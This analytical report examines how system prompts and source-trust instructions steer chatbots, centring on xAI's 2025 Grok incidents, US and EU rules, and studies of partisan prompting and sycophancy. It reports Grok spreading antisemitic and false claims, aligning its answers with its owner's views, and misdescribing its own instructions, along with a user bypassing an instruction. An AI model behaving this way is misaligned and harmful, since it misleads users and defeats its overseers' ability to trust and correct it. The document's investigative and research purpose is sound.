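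An instruction is even-handed if it treats a source the same way whichever conclusion the source reaches. Anthropic's preference for original documents meets this standard, but xAI's February 2025 instruction did not, because it excluded sources only if they accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The standard is useful because a researcher can apply it without knowing the right answer, by reversing the evidence and checking whether the model's answer changes with it. But an even-handed rule can still mislead readers. Taken literally, Anthropic's rule on persuasive writing would have Claude end an essay on the safety of a well-tested vaccine with the case against it, although Anthropic's other instruction, to state settled facts plainly, should limit the harm.

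People who prioritize disclosure accept slanted products as long as users know about the slant. Readers choose newspapers on this basis, and a deployer has its own right to express a view. On this view, Truth Social's tool and Grok's conspiracist persona are less troubling than a general assistant that discounts the press without telling users. But a label doesn't make an answer more accurate. Arya's account of the Holocaust is false however clearly Gab advertises its politics, and people can share the answer without the label.

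Most users want accuracy when they ask a factual question, which is why the rule on medicine labels looks like help and the image tool's output looks like distortion, whatever the designers intended. Accuracy is harder to use as a standard for political questions, because many of them have no agreed answer and someone has to decide which ones do.

Accuracy should be the standard where a reliable record exists, as with ballot deadlines, doses and the appearance of historical figures. Even-handedness is the better standard where informed people disagree. It is also wrong to let users think that nobody has chosen a side for them. Disclosure addresses that wrong, but it can't excuse a false statement of fact. By these standards, the July 2025 line on media viewpoints is dubious mainly because it singled out one class of source and told Grok there was no need to mention this.

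### What US rules ask of deployers

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, uses two of these standards and applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order gives Gemini's historical pictures as an example of the problem, without naming Google.

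Under that exception, a vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the order. Publishing a prompt like Arya's might therefore be enough for neutrality, but the model would still fail on truthfulness. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the fault in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

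The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) described the aim as reliable outputs free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". According to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way for users to give feedback. The list does not include the system prompt, and a model card can meet the requirement without printing it, as xAI's card for Grok 4.1 shows.

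The guidance also directs vendors to measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness when checking the effects of source-trust instructions, because a vendor chooses the test questions and may also choose the prompt it tests with.

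The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has proposed a legal theory that would also cover consumer products. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 1 July, the agency argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output "contrary to consumers’ reasonable expectations", even if the company has made no false claim. Deception would violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, quotes the draft's statement that "truth and accuracy are in many cases implicit objectives" when people use AI. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes this as extending deception law from what companies say about a product to how they design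 it.

Disclosure is again a defence, but the notice must be clear and prominent enough to overcome any contrary impression from the marketing or the design, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026). Publishing the prompt on GitHub would probably not be enough for a chatbot advertised as truth-seeking, because few users will open the file. An instruction to prefer original documents carries less risk, since users would probably expect it.

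In its announcement, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to suit the state's ideological objectives. It argued that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. The proposal followed a December 2025 presidential order on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the draft statement. EFF (2026) argues that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the agency an arbiter of which outputs are accurate enough, and that the disclaimers make this problem worse. It also argues that the FTC lacks the authority to displace state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that vague wording lets officials pressure developers in private. The wording is vague enough to cover both a hidden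 instruction to distrust newspapers and a hidden instruction to avoid racial stereotypes, and an agency under political direction would choose which to pursue. Still, the draft is right on its narrower central point that a company misleads its customers if it advertises neutral answers and secretly arranges partisan ones.

The FTC accepted comments on its draft policy statement until 31 July. Policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out, so even a final version would mainly indicate which cases the agency might bring. Neither the procurement rules nor the FTC's draft imposes a general duty to publish system prompts.

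### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains no such duty either. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark synthetic content. Article 53 requires the makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. None of these provisions mentions the system prompt. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks content. A chatbot that selects sources does something similar, but the Digital Services Act was not written with chatbots in mind.

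The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a disclosure rule. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report should include the model's system prompt and a specification of how the model is meant to behave, but it goes to the regulator rather than the public. xAI signed only that chapter, so the AI Office may hold Grok prompts that never appeared on GitHub.

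## Incident reports from 2025 and their disputed causes

Between February and July 2025, xAI had to publicly explain Grok's behaviour four times. The company blamed system prompt text for three of the incidents. In the other, Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions although its known prompt contained no instruction to do so. Outsiders could only partly check these explanations because only xAI had the complete prompts, the models and the logs.

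### February: shielding Musk and Trump

Soon after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X, and it named Musk and Trump. On 23 February, users found that the reasoning Grok displayed for this question included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation.

The instruction worked only partly. Business Insider, as quoted in Reason (2025), reported that Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title. According to VentureBeat, a user known as Wyatt Walls, who had posted screenshots of the instruction, briefly bypassed it and got a profane reply scolding both men for what they post. One likely reason is that the instruction covered only sources, and a model that ignores an article can still repeat what it learned in training.

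xAI removed the line within about a day of the first reports, though it never said when the line had gone live. Babuschkin wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point", as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. He also said that reviewers had missed the edit before a larger update. The cause is better established here than in any of the later incidents, because users saw the text in Grok's reasoning and xAI confirmed it.

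A longer-lasting change is harder to explain. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that by 13 April, Grok 2 and Grok 3 both replied that nobody could say who spread the most misinformation, even after a reporter rephrased the question. Grok also questioned the definition of misinformation, much as Musk does. xAI said the prompt had not changed. If so, the cause was probably further training or another control that the company did not disclose. Someone judging only by the answers might have concluded in April that the February instruction was still in use.

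### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May, Grok began answering questions on X with remarks about violence against white South African farmers. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, describe a user who asked how often HBO had changed its name. Grok gave the number, then immediately brought up "white genocide". When asked about the pitcher Max Scherzer's pay, it did not mention baseball at all.

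According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted. By Thursday Grok was calling the claim "widely debunked". xAI said nothing for more than a day, then announced that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15am Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company admitted that the edit had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring but did not say who had made the edit.

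The behaviour fits that account. Guzdial told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model itself would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok apologised and returned to South Africa, as one would expect if the instruction was still in its input. Riedl offered other possibilities, including a faulty round of training and an adjustment like the one that had made Anthropic's Claude constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The behaviour ended quickly, which makes these less likely but doesn't rule them out.

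The wording of the instruction is much less certain than the cause of the incident. When Nolan and Smith asked Grok for an explanation, it replied that xAI had told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. But in the HBO reply it had cited courts and experts who reject the claim, and then called itself "skeptical of both narratives". Grok therefore either followed the instruction poorly or described it inaccurately. Its explanation also mentioned that the fault had since been fixed, so it may have drawn on posts about the incident rather than on the prompt. Several users got a similar explanation while the off-topic replies were still appearing. That is somewhat better evidence, because the instruction was probably still in the model's input.

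On 15 May Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this was a side effect of the unauthorised edit, which reportedly included an instruction to doubt mainstream narratives. xAI did not say whether the statement and the edit were connected.

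Another possible explanation for the doubt about the Holocaust is the standard prompt, which xAI published the next day. It contained a company-approved warning against deferring to mainstream authority, but a single reply isn't enough to establish that the warning caused the doubt. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. If the warning was still in use then, it did not reliably produce such doubts.

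### July: the "MechaHitler" posts

The worst incident began when a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children killed by floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that on 8 July Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in far-left activism and added "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. In other posts it described putting people in camps as effective and embraced the name "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

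When users told Grok that it had misidentified the person behind the account, it acknowledged the error several times but went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation, CBS News reported. Members of a congressional task force wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Grok also wrote violent sexual fantasies about a political commentator. eWeek reported that a Turkish court restricted access to Grok's content because of its alleged insults to President Erdoğan and to Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey.

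On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Users provoked some of the posts, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) points out that others contained Nazi references nobody had asked for.

### The ablation xAI described

In its statement of 12 July, xAI blamed outdated instructions that a code update had restored to the X bot's prompt. The instructions were there for 16 hours, from about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July until xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13pm the next day.

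The set contained eleven instructions. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. One described Grok as "maximally based", slang for holding to one's views whatever others think. The source-trust instruction was the same warning against deference to "mainstream authority or media" that xAI had published in May. Another instruction barred Grok from giving links or citations, so readers had no source to check.

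xAI's ablations, as Willison (2025) quotes them, pointed to three of the eleven instructions: one about offending people who are politically correct, one to reflect a post's tone, context and language, and one to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI did not blame the instruction about source trust.

xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. In particular, xAI said, the instruction on tone made Grok give more weight to earlier posts than to responding responsibly or refusing.

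The process probably worked as follows. A user makes a hostile remark about a Jewish surname and tags Grok, which receives the remark as input. Grok has instructions to match the tone and be engaging, so a flat refusal would seem to violate them. The human-reply instruction also tells it not to repeat information from the post, which pushes it to add something new, and in such a thread the new material may be worse. Its reply becomes part of the thread, so the next time someone tags Grok there, its input contains more extreme text, some of it under its own name. xAI did not describe this feedback loop, but it follows from letting a bot read and imitate a public conversation that it also contributes to.

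The same mechanism could affect any chatbot that reads public threads and has instructions to match their tone. The severity depends on the model's post-training, and models that refuse more readily might only become rude.

xAI's description leaves out what a reader would need to judge the experiment. Three instructions that can each be present or absent make eight possible prompts. A full test would run all eight on the same threads many times and count the hateful replies. Removing one instruction at a time is quicker, but if either of two instructions is enough to cause the behaviour, removing one changes nothing and the tester may wrongly clear both. xAI did not publish its test threads, the number of runs or any rates. It did not say whether one of the lines would have been enough by itself, or whether the "politically incorrect" line published on 6 July was in the prompt during the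 tests.

### The published line as a rival explanation

Most people following the story in July blamed the published instruction that Grok should "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. The timing seemed to support this, since xAI added the line, Grok praised Hitler two days later, and xAI then removed it. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that encouraging political incorrectness would bring "a flood of politically incorrect posts". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the prompt changes appeared to have encouraged the bot to reproduce toxic content from its training data.

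Lawler noted in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* that the instructions xAI later blamed were a separate set. The table lists the events in order.

| July 2025, Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok |
| Sunday 6, hour unknown | Grok posts about Jewish "overrepresentation" in Hollywood studios |
| Sunday 6, 4:01pm | xAI publishes the lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims |
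| Monday 7, about 11pm | The code update restores the outdated instructions |
| Tuesday 8 | Grok praises Hitler; xAI disables the bot at about 3:13pm and deletes the "politically incorrect" line that night |
| By Friday 11 | The line is in the prompt for Grok 4 |

The timing of the Hitler posts supports xAI's explanation. The published line had been on GitHub for about 31 hours before the code update, and accounts of those hours describe partisan answers and insinuations about Jews, but no praise of Hitler. The praise began after the update introduced the outdated instructions. The end of the incident is less informative, because xAI silenced the bot and deleted the line on the same day, so the posts would have stopped whichever instruction was responsible.

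xAI's account does not cover the weekend, however. The Hollywood reply dates from 6 July, according to iTiger's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes*, which is a day before the 16-hour window opened. VentureBeat contrasted such replies with one from June, in which Grok had tied claims of Jewish control to "antisemitic myths". Something had already changed. It may not have been the published line either. When Grok told a user that weekend that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", another user remarked that the published prompts had not changed. xAI may have altered the live prompt before updating GitHub, or it may have altered the model or its search results.

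The record of that exchange comes from *No, Grok, No* by the blogger thezvi, who also doubted that the "politically incorrect" line could have caused the Hitler posts. Thezvi was confident that the same line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but reported no test. The post also quotes Walls, who noticed that a larger edit two days earlier had removed instructions to be cautious about X posts and web search results. Without those instructions, a model might give a troll's post as much weight as a news report. This explanation would make the removal of a source-trust instruction the main cause of the posts, but nobody outside xAI has tested it.

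Others suspected a change in training. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, said this was a likelier explanation than a system prompt. Musk had asked X users in June for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements on which to train Grok. xAI's first response on 8 July also mentioned improving the training, but four days later the company said the fault was independent of the language model. Musk then complicated this account in a post, covered by Maginative, complaining that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because too much garbage was coming in at the level of the underlying model.

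According to thezvi, users reported that the private Grok chat continued to behave normally while the public bot did not. This counts against a training change as the whole explanation. If both products used the same model, the cause was outside the model, as xAI said. But xAI may have run different versions in the two products, and people provoked the public bot far more.

The "politically incorrect" line returned within days and no similar outburst followed, which is further evidence that the line was not enough to cause one by itself. This evidence is weak, because xAI had also removed the outdated instructions, said it would block hate speech before Grok posted, and launched a new model. The line might have worsened the effect of the outdated instructions without being dangerous on its own. The Decoder reported that published prompts moved Grok's answers to the right in the New York Times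 replay test, but a shift on policy questions is much less extreme than praising Hitler.

The outdated instructions are therefore the most probable trigger for the posts of 8 July, and the published line is at most a contributor. Only xAI's own account supports its claim about which instructions mattered most. The company had a commercial interest in finding a cause it could fix by deleting instructions, since it was launching Grok 4 and Tesla announced Grok for its cars on the day of the explanation. Independent researchers could not repeat the ablation without the same model, the complete prompt and the original threads, and posts had been deleted from many of those threads.

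### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. Users soon noticed that it sometimes checked Musk's views before answering a political question. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then replied "Israel", Gizmodo reported. Others saw it do the same for abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango.

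In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt and published the full reasoning trace. The trace included statements that Grok had no personal opinions, that it was built to seek truth and that a search might help with a controversial topic. Grok then searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Willison also asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions to its search tool, and neither text mentioned Musk.

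His explanation starts with the prompt's opening line, which identifies the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI". The model learned in training that Musk owns xAI. When the question calls for an opinion the model does not have, it searches for evidence of what Grok would be expected to think, and its owner's posts are an obvious source. The prompt also includes an instruction to search when a question is controversial, and the search tool can retrieve one person's posts. Ordinary instructions can thus combine with background knowledge to produce a source preference that nobody wrote into the prompt.

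A small change in wording supports this explanation. When Willison replaced "Who do you support" with "Who should one support", the question no longer asked about Grok itself. Grok then searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for both sides instead of the one-word answer requested. In another user's test of the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". That result also fits the idea that the model was looking for an identity, and it shows how much the answer depended on where it searched.

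xAI's statement of 15 July confirmed most of this and gave the purpose of the searches as "to align itself with the company". One trace that Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes is similarly blunt: "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." The searches are stronger evidence than such comments, because they record what the model did, whereas its stated reasons may be incomplete.

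The behaviour lasted from launch until at least 11 July, and xAI announced its prompt change on 15 July. In a note in the prompt, reported on 13 July, xAI had already written that a "fix to the underlying model" was coming, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The planned fix suggests the behaviour came at least partly from training. It is unknown whether xAI had rewarded agreement with Musk, deliberately or by accident. VentureBeat reported that a published prompt contained a direct instruction to "emulate Elon's public statements", but the Grok 4 prompt that Willison extracted has no such line.

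Other models with search could in principle defer to their makers in the same way. Grok was unusually exposed because its owner often posts about politics on a network that the model can search directly.

### Spillover, obedience and chance

Spillover is a change in behaviour on matters that an instruction did not mention, so identifying it requires the instruction's text. According to one version of Grok's explanation, xAI had told it to bring up South Africa even when a question was unrelated. If that was true, the May replies that raised South Africa in answers about baseball followed the instruction, although they look like the clearest example of spillover. The doubts about the Holocaust are a better candidate, but their link to the edit is only a guess.

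The July posts are stronger evidence. None of the three instructions that xAI blamed mentions Jews, Hitler or Turkish politicians. If the ablation was sound, instructions about manner changed what Grok claimed, which suggests that a licence to offend affects more than tone. thezvi mentions another possible cause, emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Researchers have produced that effect in the laboratory, but the posts don't show whether Grok was exhibiting it or imitating hateful threads.

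It is also unclear from the incidents how often spillover happens. The task force counted more than 100 uses of one trope in an hour, but not the total number of replies. The trope would have appeared in up to 10 per cent of replies if Grok had posted 1,000 that hour, but in about 0.2 per cent if it had posted 50,000. Users were also trying to provoke Grok, and thezvi warns that posts to it can contain invisible instructions that don't appear in screenshots. Mild or dull spillover from other deployers' prompts doesn't attract such attention, so collections of incidents overrepresent the spectacular cases.

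One incident can also lead to another. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 consistently answered "Hitler" when asked for its surname and nothing else. According to xAI, the model was repeating what it had found on the web about the older model. Someone who saw only the answer could easily have blamed Grok 4's system prompt.

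## Controlled tests of political stance and factual accuracy

Anyone with access to Grok's API could rerun the system prompts that xAI had published, though nobody outside xAI could rerun the July 2025 incident itself. The New York Times tested the prompts for an article in September 2025. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that they analysed thousands of answers, so they must have asked each question many times.

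### How Grok's answers moved

By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to more than half of the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes these findings from the Times. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on the social questions, suggesting that the prompts had not shifted those answers, but the Times reported that they had moved to the left. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* agrees with the Times.

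The opposite movements suggest that xAI's prompts did not make the model uniformly more left-wing or right-wing. An instruction to distrust authority may bring out a libertarian character, who would be on the right about taxes and on the left about abortion, but the test was not designed to check this.

Of the 41 answers, at least 21 moved right and about 14 moved left. If each answer that moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about three times in ten, so the tally alone is weak evidence of a general push to the right. The difference between subjects is stronger evidence of an effect, because chance would rarely move the economic answers one way and the social answers the other.

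One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok replied that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, which permitted politically incorrect claims, it replied that data suggested "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". In June, Grok had written on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

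The June and July answers don't contradict each other, because one is about deaths and the other about incidents. A model can apparently reverse its answer to a disputed question just by switching measures, and a fact-checker who looked only for false statements might miss the change. xAI required politically incorrect claims to be "well substantiated". Grok's mention of "data and analysis" sounds like substantiation, but Grok named no dataset in that sentence.

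According to heise, Grok's answers became more conservative from May onwards, except after the first update following the antisemitic posts, which moved them sharply to the left. xAI reversed this within days. That update was probably the deletion of the line on politically incorrect claims on the night of 8 July. An example in The Decoder fits this sequence. In an answer dated 8 July, Grok said there are "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

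The prompt of 11 July is the most relevant to source trust because it included the instruction to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". According to The Decoder's chronology, the permission to be politically incorrect did not return until 15 July. If so, Grok's answers moved to the right when the prompt contained the instruction about the media but not that permission. However, the same prompt also included an instruction to act more independently, and xAI's separate file for Grok 4 already contained the permission on 11 July. The cause therefore depends on which file the reporters used. An ablation that removed only the sentence about the media would make the cause much clearer.

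The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without the public product's editorial instructions. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, much as ChatGPT or Gemini would. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant was a deliberate editorial choice. The comparison supports that conclusion if both versions used the same model. The model may still have a slant of its own, since ChatGPT and Gemini tend to score left of centre on political questionnaires.

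### What a replay isolates and what it misses

A replay test isolates the effect of the prompt by changing nothing else, whereas a live product can change in several ways at once. WBUR (2025) recounts that a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's own. Outsiders can't tell from the two answers whether xAI had edited the prompt, the model or the search results.

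Controlled tests are less realistic than live use. Grok's live answer in June about right-wing violence matched neither of the replayed answers, though the wording and context may also have differed. If the reporters ran their questions without search, they probably also missed most of the effect of the line about media viewpoints.

The bot on X also receives the conversation around a question. *Grok in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people use Grok on X, found that requests for fact-checks are more common deep in threads, while requests for opinions and advice are more common at the start. A question sent alone through the API resembles the start of a thread, so it is least like the fact-check requests, where an instruction about sources probably matters most.

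Companies also change their models without telling anyone. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They combined 573 questions with 22 variations in wording or instructions, for a total of 12,606 queries. Campaign events should not have affected the answers to some of these, so a change in those answers suggested that the system had changed. The researchers found gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, and others had no known cause. Most were mild but persisted across many questions.

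Cen and colleagues do not discuss Grok in detail, but the problem applies to any replay. Running a prompt from May on an August model shows what the prompt does to the August model. To recover what users saw in May, a researcher would also need the May model, and companies often withdraw old versions. Researchers could run the same kind of test on Claude, because Anthropic has published dated prompts since 2024, though without the instructions that govern search.

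### Partisan roles in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can vary a prompt more systematically than xAI did and test many models at once. Most assign the model a political character instead of telling it which sources to trust. They measure how far a system prompt can shift a model's answers when it is written to do so.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They replaced the default system prompt with a description of a character who was economically left or right, or socially libertarian or authoritarian, each at three levels of intensity. The descriptions were 70 to 250 words long and addressed the model directly, with phrases such as "You believe". The model then had to respond to each of 70 political statements with one of five labels, from "strongly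 disagree" to "strongly agree". They tested each model ten times with each of the 12 characters and ten times with an unprompted baseline, collecting 63,700 answers in total.

The assigned character accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in economic scores and 93 per cent in social scores. The choice of model accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 per cent. Differences in how particular models reacted to particular characters accounted for a further 8 and 5 per cent. A neutral prompt of the same length did not have the same effect, so the models were responding to the content of the character prompts.

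Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the characters explain a high share of the variation partly because their study used characters from across the political spectrum. They cite another study that kept the character fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, in which the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variation. Each percentage depends on what the researchers chose to vary. The small share due to the model is more informative, because a model that held its position or refused to play the part would have raised it. No model did either to any great extent, and the models refused only 1.19 per cent of the time even when the prompt explicitly allowed refusal.

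This result covers Grok 4.3 and its rivals, so there is little sign that Grok is unusually easy or hard to steer once a deployer writes an explicit role. When playing the authoritarian characters, the seven models also tended to shift their answers on the same questions, with a rank correlation of 0.79. One model's results therefore help somewhat in predicting another's, at least for prompts of this kind.

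Smaller models can respond less predictably to partisan prompts, and may move in the opposite direction from the one a deployer intended. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to the prompt. The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. The left-libertarian label worked on Llama-3.1-8B and on all models with at least 70 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), but it moved three other small models to the right. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, moved further right on economic questions under the left-libertarian label than under the right-authoritarian one.

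A role can also change how a model judges other people's claims. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small open models that they were a "typical", left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The models then rated how likely they were to endorse each text, from 1 to 5. Half of the texts used propaganda techniques such as slogans, name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear.

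For tweets that used these techniques, the average rating was about 2.1 for the typical user, 2.4 for the left-leaning user and 3.4 for the right-leaning user. The pattern was weaker for news articles, at about 3.1, 3.0 and 3.6 respectively. All the tweets were about the war in Ukraine, so the models may have judged that their content would appeal more to one side. The models may also have been imitating a stereotype of right-leaning users rather than becoming more gullible. Even so, they rated the same inflammatory text quite differently when only the opening description of the user changed.

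The characters in these experiments are closer to the prompt of Gab's Arya, which lists beliefs, than to anything xAI published for the main Grok assistant. A sentence that casts doubt on media viewpoints does not tell a model what to think about taxes, so it probably affects stance much less than a 200-word statement of beliefs does. The mixed shifts in Grok's answers in the Times test are consistent with this.

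### Whether left and right shifts are equal

Several experiments have found that models move further to the right than to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, measured this with a single sentence about the user, similar to a note a product might store in user memory. The sentence was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" in one condition, and identified the user as a progressive Democrat in another.

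The study tested six models on three questionnaires and collected 30,990 answers. Its main measure used the 500 survey items on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the items. The conservative sentence reduced this to between 14 and 43 per cent, depending on the model, and the progressive sentence raised it to between 85 and 93 per cent.

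On a separate test of political attitudes, scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), the conservative sentence moved five of the six models past the midpoint to the right. GPT-5 went from about −1.07 to 0.47, while GPT-4o, the exception, moved from −1.12 to −0.50. Cen and colleagues tested earlier models with statements such as "I am a Democrat" and found that GPT models reacted least and Gemini models most, with Claude models in between. Resistance to such cues therefore varies between developers and doesn't necessarily increase with newer versions.

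Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one, measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters. A different statistical model of the same data gave a ratio of about 13, and the simple share of items gave roughly three. The rightward shift was larger by all three measures, but the ratio varies too much to treat "eight times" as a general property of language models.

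Much of the imbalance may come from where the models start. Suppose an economic scale runs from 0 on the far right to 100 on the far left, and a model scores 65 without instructions. A left-wing prompt moves it to 95 and a right-wing prompt moves it to 5. The rightward move is 60 points and the leftward move is 30, although both end 5 points from the extreme. Bućan and colleagues argue that earlier audits reached conflicting results because some measured how far a model moved and others measured how close it came to the target.

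Törnberg and Schimmel's results fit this account. The models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right under the conservative sentence, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as evidence against the idea that models resist conservative views. The correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it comes from only six models and each shift is measured from the model's starting position. If every model ended at the same point, those that started further left would have moved further.

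As well as responding unevenly to left and right, models can respond unevenly to wording for and against a policy position. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), questions worded in favour of a position moved nine models' answers an average of 0.74 points towards it, compared with a standard survey question, while questions worded against it moved them only 0.23 points the other way. The experiment could not determine whether the difference came from the models' initial views or from a greater readiness to agree.

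Grok's starting point may differ from that of other models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, which is not significantly different from zero because its scores varied widely between scenarios. If the imbalance comes from the starting point, a partisan prompt should move that version of Grok about equally far in the conservative or liberal direction.

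### The case against political questionnaires

Most of these results come from questionnaires that force a model to pick an answer, and critics object that people rarely use chatbots this way. Someone who asks about a wealth tax usually gets several paragraphs with arguments on both sides. The model can also decline to take a position, as Grok did under the May prompt when asked about political violence. A five-label scale reduces either response to a single label. Antelmi and colleagues concede that a single number doesn't capture a model's reasoning or uncertainty, and that their ratings depended partly on the wording of the prompt.

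Törnberg and Schimmel add the more basic objection that the questionnaire itself may influence the answers. They asked the models to describe the person who was probably asking. In 94 per cent of 353 replies, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format as the clue. In another test, the models first had to say which answer the asker wanted to hear. They chose the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about the asker, 87 per cent when the asker was a progressive Democrat, and 19 per cent when the asker was a conservative Republican.

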